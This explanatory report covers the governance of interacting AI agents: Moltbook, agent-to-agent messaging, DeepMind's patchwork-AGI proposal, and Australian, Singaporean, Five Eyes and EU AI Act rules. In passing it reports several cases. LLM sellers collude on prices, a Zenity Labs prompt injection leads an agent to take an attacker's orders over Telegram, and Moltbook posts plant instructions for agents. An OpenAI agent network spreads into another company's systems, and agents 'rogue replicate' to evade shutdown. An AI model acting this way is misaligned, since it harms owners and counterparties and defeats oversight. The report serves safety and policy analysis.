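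Owners shape much of what an agent posts, even when it posts on schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, which makes the agent "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". If an owner wrote a file calling for a new religion and left the agent to preach every four hours, Li's method would count that agent as autonomous.

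It was just as hard to tell how many people were involved. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. An unsecured database also let people post as any agent, so an account's owner may not have written its posts. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. One operator may have controlled all four, but the comments varied enough that Li also considers several operators possible. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of 15 days of posts, cautions that its researchers did not verify that every account was an agent.

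Agents on Moltbook also interacted little with each other. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. Most agents responded to whatever new post they saw. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed a much larger collection of more than 4 million posts and found that activity and popularity were distributed much as they are on human forums. This similarity doesn't establish how independent the agents were, because people were prompting many of them.

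The site survived the breach and the publicity. In February it tried to keep people from posting by adding a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person, but a person can get past it by having a model solve it. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed price. By June, the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them (7%) as human-verified.

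### Personal agents that contact each other

Anyone could read the conversations on Moltbook, but readers could not tell who was behind them. Personal agents, by contrast, talk in private, often on behalf of owners who know each other.

In September 2026, users of the personal agent Instinct described having their agents contact the agents of relatives and partners. Hylak (2026) gives two examples in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* One user told an agent to ask a sister's agent for her Netflix code. Another had her agent contact her boyfriend's agent to plan a surprise, then posted the message his agent had sent him. These anecdotes show that people use the feature, but not how often or how well it works.

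They also leave it unclear what the owners can see. The boyfriend heard from his agent, but the anecdote doesn't show whether he could read the whole exchange, and Instinct seems to have no public documentation that settles this. If owners depend on their agents' summaries, the sister would find out that her agent had given away the code only if the agent told her. A full record open to both owners would solve that problem, but it would also reveal any surprise one owner was planning for the other.

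Hylak explains why ordinary permissions don't work well for these exchanges. When an agent looks up its owner's emails, software can restrict the search to that owner's account, and nothing the agent reads can change the restriction. But an agent with access to all of its owner's information has to decide what to tell another agent. Hylak would let a roommate's agent ask whether Hylak had recently bought dish soap, but not what Hylak's most embarrassing purchase was, even though answering either question requires the same list of orders.

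Hylak predicts that security will therefore depend more on the model's judgement, including its grasp of social conventions. Some models in the marketplace experiment obeyed text that a dishonest business had written, which is a reason for caution. Software can also do more than Hylak acknowledges. A company could offer a tool that lets the agent check only whether someone has bought a particular household item in the past month, without seeing the whole list. It could not build such a tool for every question friends might reasonably ask, so the model would still have to make some decisions.

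Existing guidance doesn't help much here. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, and do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents.

### Can a group have abilities that no member has?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a broader argument against checking agents only one at a time. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argue that it could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally capable alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will first appear as a single system, which its developer can test before release.

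Their argument starts from the fact that agents are good at different things. One may be good at finding documents, another at extracting figures and a third at running calculations. An orchestrator can combine them to produce a financial report that none could produce alone. Companies have a reason to use such combinations, because they prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general model when the specialist is good enough. Common protocols such as Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to find and hire each other. If enough skills became available this way, the network as a whole could become generally capable without anyone having planned it. No developer would own the whole network, so nobody would necessarily test it or notice what it could do.

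The evidence supports parts of this argument. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis but worse on other tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools, so the gain came from dividing the work rather than combining different specialists. The unauthorised network at OpenAI is stronger evidence that agents can combine their work without a planned orchestrator, and its investigators believed the network achieved some things no member could have achieved alone. But those agents were attempting closely related tasks, so their results don't show general ability.

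Moltbook is evidence that adding agents does not by itself make a network more capable. It had far more agents than the OpenAI network, but they rarely answered each other and had no common task. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that numbers are enough. Their argument depends on agents being able to find and use each other's skills, which is still uncommon between agents with no prior connection, even when protocols are available.

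The economic premise has also become less certain. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that took people more than three hours. Single agents now manage much longer tasks, so fewer tasks need specialists. Specialists could still be cheaper, but a company may prefer one capable model because coordinating ten agents adds trouble and risk.

Even so, checking each agent separately is not enough. Lee's experiment used only four simple agents, yet it produced market results that tests of single models failed to predict. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the patchwork argument and identifies a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system. The case for testing groups of agents is therefore much stronger than the case for expecting AGI to emerge from them.

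### A controlled market

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing agents' dealings through specially designed markets. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), distinguishes markets by how freely they connect to the rest of the economy. They range from a sealed market for experiments to the existing human economy, with agents trading in it directly. Tomašev and colleagues favour a market between these extremes, where agents can affect the outside world only through defined and monitored channels.

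The first of the proposal's four layers of protection is the market's own rules. Each agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, and any agents it created would be tied to that owner too. Agents would build up reputations, and before taking on risky work they would pay a deposit that they would forfeit if they misbehaved. Every transaction would go into a record that nobody could alter. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity surged, and small charges could discourage agents from flooding each other with messages.

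The second layer would require each agent to meet minimum safety standards before entering. The third is monitoring, including a search for groups of agents that are becoming unusually capable together. The fourth is laws on liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power. Tomašev and colleagues compare liability for a group of agents to company law, which can hold a firm responsible without first settling which employee was at fault.

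Market rules could correct some of these problems. A marketplace could release offers at the same time, which would remove the advantage of replying fast. Verifying owners would have made it easier to see how few people were behind Moltbook's agents. Tacit collusion would be harder to police. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for signs of price-fixing in the market's records, but ordinary competition can also produce identical prices. Lee could tell the difference by calculating the competitive price from the costs and demand set in the experiment. A real marketplace would have to estimate costs and demand.

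Tomašev and colleagues identify several weaknesses in their own proposal. A market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that allows this could also let harm spread beyond the market. They want people to approve important actions, yet agents could overwhelm those people with requests or manipulate them. In the pump delivery, a person would have had at most a few minutes to examine the customs form. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Whoever controls the market's central systems could abuse that control, and a group of agents could capture those systems and do the same.

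Another objection is that people can stay out of a controlled market. Users of personal agents already let them contact each other, so the market's proponents would have to offer those users something better or persuade governments to make it compulsory. So far the market is a research proposal, and no working marketplace has adopted it in full. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still need to be developed.

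### What a short life changes

A temporary agent has no reputation to lose, so any penalty has to fall on its owner or on the service that started it. A deposit that the owner pays before the work begins can penalize the owner even where new identities are so easy to create that a reputation register doesn't work. But the marketplace would have to keep the deposit for longer than the agent exists. If it returned the money when the pump arrived, the owner would have nothing left to forfeit when the customs officer found the false form three weeks later.

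Short lives should also make collusion harder, because an agent that will not be there next round has no reason to worry about retaliation. Keppo and colleagues express this as a condition. If *D* is the profit from undercutting, *C* the profit from keeping prices high and *N* the competitive profit, a seller will keep its price high only if

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*),

where δ is how much it values profit in the next round compared with profit now. With the figures from Lee's market, the threshold is

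(0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) = 0.14 / 0.26 ≈ 0.54.

A seller would hold its price if it values the next round at 54% or more of the present one (δ ≥ 0.54), and would undercut if it cares only about the present (δ = 0).

Keppo and colleagues ran markets with two sellers, using an open model from DeepSeek, and their results fit this prediction. When they told both agents to value future profits highly, prices settled about 22% above the competitive level. When they told both to consider only the present, prices were close to that level, and with one agent of each kind, prices ended 10% above it. This is good evidence that an agent's goals affect collusion, but weaker evidence that its lifespan does, because the agents told to consider only the present ran for just as long as the others. A company could start a new agent for each price change and still tell every one to maximise the company's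 long-run profit.

Lee's agents needed little continuity. In each round, the model received only its instructions, a table of the last 20 rounds and two notes of up to 40 words each from the previous round, so a new instance given the same material would have been in the same position as the one it replaced. Most markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds, which would take half an hour if prices changed every minute. The Claude and Gemini agents opened at the same high prices in every run, without needing time to learn to do so.

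Honest cooperation can survive in the same way if a new agent inherits a reliable record of who delivered on time. Without one, every agent starts as a stranger, as in Microsoft's market. The records are therefore a better target for regulation than the agents' lifespans. When Keppo and colleagues stopped one of two patient sellers from seeing its rival's past prices, prices fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it, even though both agents kept running.

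## Government guidance from Australia, Singapore and the Five Eyes partners

Reid and colleagues organised their August 2026 study for the Australian government around who is in a position to apply each safeguard. For example, a marketplace could hide sellers' past prices from each other's agents, but no single seller could. Earlier that year, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the security agencies of five countries had published advice for organisations that deploy agents.

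### Three tiers of common rules

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common, which gives three tiers.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's permissions, controls the networks and files the agents use, and can stop any of them.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. They may write the rules together, or one party, such as a marketplace, may set them for everyone. The rules need both a contract that settles obligations, disputes and liability, and shared technical systems for identity, messages and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both follow the same international framework.

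In open environments, agents interact without any common authority. Some of their owners may adopt the same standards voluntarily, but nobody can make the rest do so. A company therefore has to assume that a stranger's agent may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative.

The main safeguards for the four oversight tasks change as follows:

| Task | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
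|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | It logs every step and ties each agent to a named owner | Each company signs its own records, and a shared identity system lets investigators join them | A company can identify its own agents, but strangers' agents may have no identity it can check |
| Authorisation | It narrows permissions at each hand-over and checks them again before sensitive actions | Both agents restate the terms before committing, and a cooling-off period lets people cancel | A company can cap its own agents' number and spending |
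| Supervision | It limits each reviewer's workload and gives reviewers the power to stop agents | Participants report incidents, and shared systems monitor the whole group | A company can supervise only its own agents |
| Evaluation | It tests the assembled system | Participants test their agents together | A company tests its agents against simulated attackers |

A company in the second or third tier still needs the safeguards from the first, so it has no less work to do itself, but those safeguards cover less of the risk. Even shared safeguards have limits. If the haulier signs its record of the pump delivery, it cannot later deny having made the record, but the signature does not prove that the record is true.

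### Where the pump delivery belongs

The repair firm's four agents form a system under singular governance, and so do the haulier's two. The combined system's tier depends on what the two companies have agreed. Reid and colleagues put freight brokers in the second tier. Their example is HappyRobot, whose agents negotiate rates with carriers for companies such as DHL, although the carriers' negotiators are still mostly human. If the repair firm and the haulier had both accepted a freight exchange's rules on customs forms, records and disputes, their combined system would also be in the second tier.

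If the transport sub-agent had simply found the haulier's agent card and made a booking, the delivery would be in the third tier. The Agent2Agent protocol would give the two agents a common message format but would not determine who is responsible for a false form. The tier depends on the two agents with the least in common, so a single unknown subcontractor could move an otherwise well-governed delivery into the third tier.

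A company can also change tier without doing anything. Suppose the haulier built and tested its booking agent to answer emails from people. The haulier governs the only agent involved. Then a customer starts using an agent to write the emails. They arrive at the same address and look much the same, but the system now includes an agent that the haulier neither chose nor tested. If the customer has an account and keeps to the haulier's terms of use, the system is in the second tier. If the haulier doesn't know who the customer is, or can't rely on them to keep to the terms, it is in the third.

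This matters because the haulier may have been relying on the customer to catch mistakes. A manager might have objected to "returning from repair" in a booking summary, while an agent might have accepted it at once. The haulier also has no dependable way to tell whether it is dealing with a person or an agent. It could set up a separate booking channel for agents, but an undeclared agent can still use the one for people. Reid and colleagues note that tests meant to prove that a user is human have drawbacks of their own, and that capable agents increasingly pass them.

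An outsider can also lead an agent outside the environment its owner governs. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection and take orders from an attacker over Telegram. The remedy is to let an agent connect only to approved services and to have it treat any address a stranger supplies as text, without connecting to it.

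Reid and colleagues also state that an organisation enters the second or third tier "by choosing to operate there". These cases fit that statement poorly, and the OpenAI incident fits it even less well. OpenAI governed every agent in its test and no outsider lured them, but they ended up inside the systems of a company with which OpenAI had no agreement about them. The detailed accounts of the incident came out 16 days after the study. A company that sorts its systems into tiers should therefore check the classification both before deploying them and while they run.

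### Failures that matter for temporary agents

Many of the failures Reid and colleagues describe can affect any agent, but some are easier or harder to deal with when agents are short-lived.

Misunderstood hand-overs are the most relevant to the pump delivery. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with a form with fixed fields. In their example, a company's chatbot asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields would have made it stop and ask. A compulsory choice between "new" and "returning from repair" might also have prevented the false customs form. Temporary agents especially need such forms, because the agent that wrote an unclear message may have ended before anyone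 can ask what it meant.

A form is less reliable between companies because they may interpret its fields differently. The repair firm might use "authorised" to mean that the manager has approved the cost, while the haulier takes it as permission to sign customs papers. The companies would have to agree on what the terms mean as well as which fields to include.

Agents may also make deals that their principals did not authorise. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a manager mistakenly allows a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its limit only when negotiations began days earlier, agrees to a price above $10,000. A nine-minute delivery leaves less time for permissions to become outdated, but also for anyone to notice that they were wrong from the start. A cooling-off period would help only if the notice went to the manager,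 since the firm's agents would all have ended by then. It would also delay every booking, which may be unacceptable for a pump that has to arrive by Thursday.

Ending an agent does little to stop instructions that tell each agent to pass them on. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook within 72 hours. An agent that reads a post containing such instructions may pass them on before it ends, and its replacement may read the same post. One defence is to label each piece of text with its origin and keep that label each time the text is passed on. Investigators could then find the source after the agents have ended, if every company along the way had kept the labels.

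The opposite danger is that agents keep running when they should have ended. Reid and colleagues describe "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, obtain their own computing power and evade shutdown. The company that deployed them believes they have ended, but others can still trace their actions to it. Spending limits and less capable models reduce the risk, but Reid and colleagues place this problem at the edge of what such a company can address.

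### Problems that nobody owns

Reid and colleagues also identify work that no existing organisation is in a position to do, or has taken on:

- **Issuing identities.** Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues them. Websites had a similar problem with security certificates until Let's Encrypt began to issue them free and automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could do this for agents with government funding, but none has volunteered.
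- **Connecting identity systems.** Agents built with different suppliers' tools may be unable to check each other's identities. No institution is clearly responsible for making the systems compatible.
- **Running a reliable reputation system.** It would have to resist fake identities and encourage people to report bad experiences, which requires an agreement across platforms that no single operator can impose.
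- **Stopping a failure that spreads across platforms.** Each operator can halt its own service, but nobody can coordinate a wider halt, and an operator that triggered one might be liable for the interruption.
- **Watching the whole population.** A marketplace can monitor the agents that trade on it. In an open environment, nobody has that view.
- **Keeping messages readable.** Agents may drift into shorthand that people cannot follow, and nobody has the job of preventing it.

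Part of the identity problem is easier to solve for short-lived agents. Without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid, so current systems use credentials that expire quickly and need frequent renewal. Reid and colleagues consider this a poor fit for long-running agents. It would suit the haulier's agent, which needs a credential for only four minutes, although a trusted party would still have to issue it.

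Learning from failures is another collective problem. Companies discover many failures internally and have little reason to publish them, so public databases mostly contain dramatic cases. Reid and colleagues want a place to collect the subtler failures. For temporary agents, companies would have to report quickly, before deleting the logs.

### The assumption that agents persist

Reid and colleagues' discussion of open environments is mainly about persistent agents, which have long-term roles and can accumulate money, information and influence. This focus makes sense for some of the dangers they consider, such as a capable agent that might earn more, buy more computing power and become more capable still. But it leaves out the transport sub-agent that hires an unknown haulier and ends after seven minutes.

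Such an agent, unlike a persistent one, may leave the haulier's agent with nowhere to send a complaint if the haulier disputes the bill the next day. Reid and colleagues recognise that agents' identities are transient and that threats of dismissal or liability do not work on agents. They also note that informal habits can survive the agents that started them, as happened on the OpenAI message board. But they do not develop these points into an account of groups that persist while their members change.

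Companies usually approve a new system after listing everything it will do, which is impossible for a general-purpose agent. For future risk assessments, Reid and colleagues suggest that a company could instead approve an agent's plans, or let the agent build up a record as an apprentice does. An agent that lasts minutes has no time to build up a record, although its design could do so over thousands of runs. Approving plans suits temporary agents better, as long as somebody can check each plan quickly enough.

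### What Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies advise

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to help organisations adopt agents with more confidence, whether they build the agents or buy them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more cautious. The directorate wrote it with security agencies from its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this would rule out agents for at least the payments and the customs form in the pump delivery. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so practice already goes beyond this advice.

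| Subject | Singapore | Five Eyes agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | A supervising agent can call specialist agents as tools, and each agent can have its own tools and permissions | Agents may not change their own permissions; delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what |
| Identity | Organisations use identity management and access controls to keep agents' actions traceable | Each agent has its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a register, and systems refuse any agent that is not in it |
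| Human approval | People approve significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and organisations regularly audit whether this still works | Designers or operators decide when an action needs approval, and agents may not take high-impact actions without it |
| Agents of other organisations | Organisations define responsibilities with outside suppliers and count third-party products as a risk factor | Organisations check that outside components, including agents, come from trusted sources, and keep a register of them |

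The agencies' advice on sub-agents is more specific but ambiguous. They tell organisations to prohibit "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This could mean that every delegation needs approval, or that an agent may delegate without approval if it sets an expiry time and records the grant chain. Under the first reading, a system that starts 300 sub-agents would need either 300 approvals or a rule that grants them in advance.

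Their register also needs adapting to short lives. The agencies recommend comparing it periodically with the agents that are actually running. Suppose the repair firm did this once an hour, and someone had started an unregistered agent that ran for nine minutes. The chance that the check would fall within those nine minutes is

9 / 60 = 15%.

For an agent that ran for one minute, like the customs sub-agent, it would be less than 2%. Refusing access to unregistered agents works better because it doesn't depend on timing, but software would have to register each legitimate agent as it starts. This control would fail if an unregistered sub-agent could use its parent's key.

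IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously supervise every agent at scale. It describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit the work afterwards. The current version of its guidance also recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule agents and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves every customs form within two seconds is probably not reading the forms. Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers more directly by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch.

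The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, and would add a person when the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues recommend using different models for joint decisions and hiding each agent's first answer from the others, because agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake.

These measures might not have caught the false customs form. The haulier might have classed such forms as routine, and a reviewer would have needed the repair firm's order to check the form against.

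Advice on other organisations' agents is least useful when the agent belongs to a stranger. The Five Eyes agencies mainly treat such agents as components that an organisation can inspect before adding them to its own system. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that IMDA's May update added practices and case studies on third-party agents. Those practices can help a firm that buys an agent from a supplier under contract. But the haulier's agent represents the other party to a deal, and the haulier may start a new instance for every booking. The repair firm can check the haulier, but it cannot inspect each instance. Reid and colleagues' second and third tiers address this situation more directly.

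### Force, revisions and evidence

All three documents are advice. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Five Eyes agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on their guidance. Reid and colleagues list safeguards that could work "in principle" and leave the choice to each organisation, and their study does not commit the Australian government to any action. Two companies could still make any of this advice binding on each other by writing it into a contract.

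Singapore's framework has changed fastest. The first version appeared on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added a section on the risks of multi-agent systems. IMDA calls the framework a living document, so companies that adopt it should expect further changes. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May. That guidance also describes the field as likely to change, and the relevant standards as immature.

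Singapore has the best evidence that its guidance is being used. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* reports that the May version includes more than ten case studies of real deployments. Contributors include Google, Tencent, Workday and the bank OCBC, and IMDA added its own case study on applying the framework to OpenClaw. These show that organisations have found ways to apply the advice. But IMDA asked for examples of how the framework can be applied, and companies have little reason to submit their failures.

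Evidence that the advice reduces failures is much weaker. The Five Eyes agencies illustrate their guidance with invented scenarios and report no measurements of its effect. They write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate agents' security reliably. Reid and colleagues cite experiments on particular failures and safeguards, but warn that test conditions differ widely from real use. IMDA likewise expects agents to need new testing methods.

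A company could test some of the advice itself. Suppose that 1% of the repair firm's deliveries lead to a false customs form, and that structured hand-overs would halve this. The firm could use them for a random half of its deliveries and compare the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 4,700 deliveries in each group. At 40 deliveries a day, the test would take about 235 working days. Someone would also have to compare every form with the goods, because no one can tell from a form alone whether it is false.

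## The EU AI Act applied to a temporary network of agents

The European Union's AI Act is law, unlike the guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies, and a company that breaks it can face a heavy fine. The Act places duties on companies and other organisations, never on agents. It should therefore still work for temporary agents, because the companies exist after the agents have ended. It is harder to apply when agents from several companies work together, because someone must first settle which company is responsible for what.

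### The roles in the pump delivery

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name (Article 3(3)). A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (Article 3(4)). Companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as the language models that agents run on, have separate duties. The Act also applies to providers based outside the EU if they supply the EU market, according to the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

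No article of the AI Act defines an agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically combines such a model with some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system. Amendments adopted in July 2026 name "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess whether AI systems comply.

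Suppose both companies in the pump delivery are in Germany and the warehouse is in Switzerland. The repair firm subscribes to an agent from a software company. The haulier paid a contractor to build its agent and runs it under its own name.

| Party | Role under the Act |
|---|---|
| Software company | provider of the repair firm's agent system |
| Repair firm | deployer of that system |
| Haulier | provider and deployer of its own system |
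| Companies that supply the language models | providers of general-purpose models |

### One system, two or six?

The Act's duties apply to each AI system, but its definition of a system does not specify where one ends and the next begins. Each of the six agents could meet the definition on its own. The most natural count is two systems, because the repair firm's four agents come from one product and the haulier's two from another.

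The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems points to a different answer. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that several systems count as one for this purpose if they form a more complex system in which each one's output influences decisions. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that this covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If the same test applied to the pump delivery, all six agents might form one system, because the transport sub-agent's wording influenced the customs form.

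Without the rule, a company could divide a decision about someone's job among five agents and argue that none of them made it. But the rule works best for a system that somebody assembled. Nobody assembled these six agents, and treating them as one system does not make anyone its provider.

### New instances and new roles

The transport sub-agent did not exist until minute 1, but it is probably not a new system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, distinguishes a "type and model" of system from its "individual units". If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system into service before the duties start, later units of the same design share its grace period. This passage concerns only the grace period, but the same reasoning fits agents, because otherwise the repair firm's 160 agents a day would count as 160 new systems.

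Sub-agents are harder to classify when the orchestrator invents their roles, as Moonshot's does. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose that was assessed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. This would be easy to write for a customs sub-agent with a single permission, but for an orchestrator that may delegate to any agent with a public card, the inventory could list only kinds of connection.

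Article 25(1) makes a company the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The article applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and an orchestrator agent is none of these. If an orchestrator began ranking job applicants without being instructed to, it might be unclear who had changed the system's purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) close part of this gap. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them from the start. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. This would cover many general-purpose agents, but not a narrow booking agent that acted outside its intended purpose. DLA Piper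 (2026) notes that the draft is non-binding and that its consultation was due to close on 23 July.

### A delivery that counts as high-risk

The original pump delivery is not high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, and the entry on border control concerns people, not goods. The false form is therefore mainly a matter for customs law.

The haulier's agent might also choose the driver, ranking drivers by how often they have been late or turned down jobs. Annex III would then apply, because it covers systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour. Article 6(3) exempts some minor uses, but this agent would not qualify because it profiles people.

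The haulier would not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. For Annex III uses, they were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amended Article 113 moves the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in a different chapter that was not postponed. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed, so the two articles have little practical effect until those rules apply.

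Under the grace period, the haulier could put its agent into service in November 2027 and keep starting new instances for years without taking on these duties, as long as it made no significant change to the agent's design.

For a system that the duties do cover, they work as follows:

| Article | What it requires | After the agents have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider builds in automatic logging over the system's lifetime | Nobody can add missing entries, so logging must work from the start |
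| 19 and 26(6) | The provider and the deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | The logs must outlast the agents |
| 14 and 26(2) | The provider makes human oversight possible, and the deployer assigns competent people to it | People can still reverse some decisions but cannot stop the agents |
| 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system and reports any serious incident to the provider and the authorities | The duty still applies to incidents found later |
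| 72 | The provider collects data on performance, including interaction with other AI systems where relevant | The provider needs records from past runs |
| 73 | The provider reports a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it | The deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident |

Six months is an improvement on the 30 days for which Claude Code keeps transcripts by default. But each company has to keep only the logs it controls, so the repair firm would still depend on the haulier's logs. Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for, and sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The haulier might log that its customs sub-agent received a message, but not what the message said, and argue that this satisfied Article 12.

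Article 14 requires that people can interrupt a system with a stop button or something similar. The haulier's agents ran for only four minutes, so a button alone would achieve little. It would be better for the agent to wait for a dispatcher's approval before assigning the driver. If the dispatcher noticed a bad choice the next morning, they could still reassign the job before Thursday.

Suppose the agent counted sick days as refused jobs, so that a driver with a chronic illness got hardly any work. This might be unlawful discrimination, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights is a serious incident under Article 3(49). The haulier would have to report it after finding a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. It would not need to identify which instance made each ranking. Hundreds of instances may have treated the driver the same way, and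 the pattern would be easier to see in their combined logs than in the logs of any one instance.

Article 73(6) also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This is especially useful for temporary agents, because the model and its instructions outlast the instances. The list kept by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, includes detailed guidance on incident reports only in draft form.

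### Do the existing roles cover the whole network?

The case that they do rests on the Act's broad definitions and the draft rule on combined systems. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons called that rule "a particularly helpful signal" as agentic systems become more common. The duties on model companies also support the case. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* points to requirements to evaluate models for collusion and miscoordination, and to mitigations that include techniques for safe ecosystems of agents. A model company would then have to consider how its models behave in groups, including groups that other companies form.

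*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues instead that the division between provider and deployer "collapses in composite agentic architectures". Its example is a deployer that runs a freely available model in a loop and connects it to a live database. This is not a strong example, because the Act allows one company to be both provider and deployer. A company that builds a system around someone else's model and uses it under its own name is already that system's provider, as the haulier is here.

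*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act, though not necessarily high-risk ones. It also identifies a more serious difficulty, which is that agents widen the gaps in what model providers, system providers and deployers know. In the pump delivery, the software company knows how its agent hands over work and the haulier knows how its own agent reads a request, but neither company knows both.

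Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies AI systems, tools or services used in it, with an exception for some open-source components. The July amendments added fines for breaking this rule. Suppose the haulier's agent found a route-planning agent through its public card in minute 5 and used that agent's answer to choose a driver. The haulier would need an agreement with the route-planning agent's owner before relying on the answer, so it would probably have to limit its own agent to approved suppliers. That would take the haulier's agent out of Reid and colleagues' open tier.

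The Commission is therefore right that the Act covers each agent, but its critics have a reasonable concern about the group, because two providers may each meet the Act's requirements for their own system without anyone testing the two together. Article 72 requires the haulier to analyse its system's interaction with other systems where relevant, but does not require the repair firm to hand over its logs. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25, and describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Some legal scholars would make the group itself a legal entity.

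### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

Enforcement has begun for the part of the Act that covers general-purpose models. Providers' duties started in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, cover how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts.

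The Commission's AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and it can order a company to keep data and documents. Such an order would preserve the logs of agents that had ended, but only if it arrived before the company deleted those logs. Supervision of the pump delivery would be split if the software company had made its own model. The AI Office would then supervise the software company, and a German authority would supervise the haulier.

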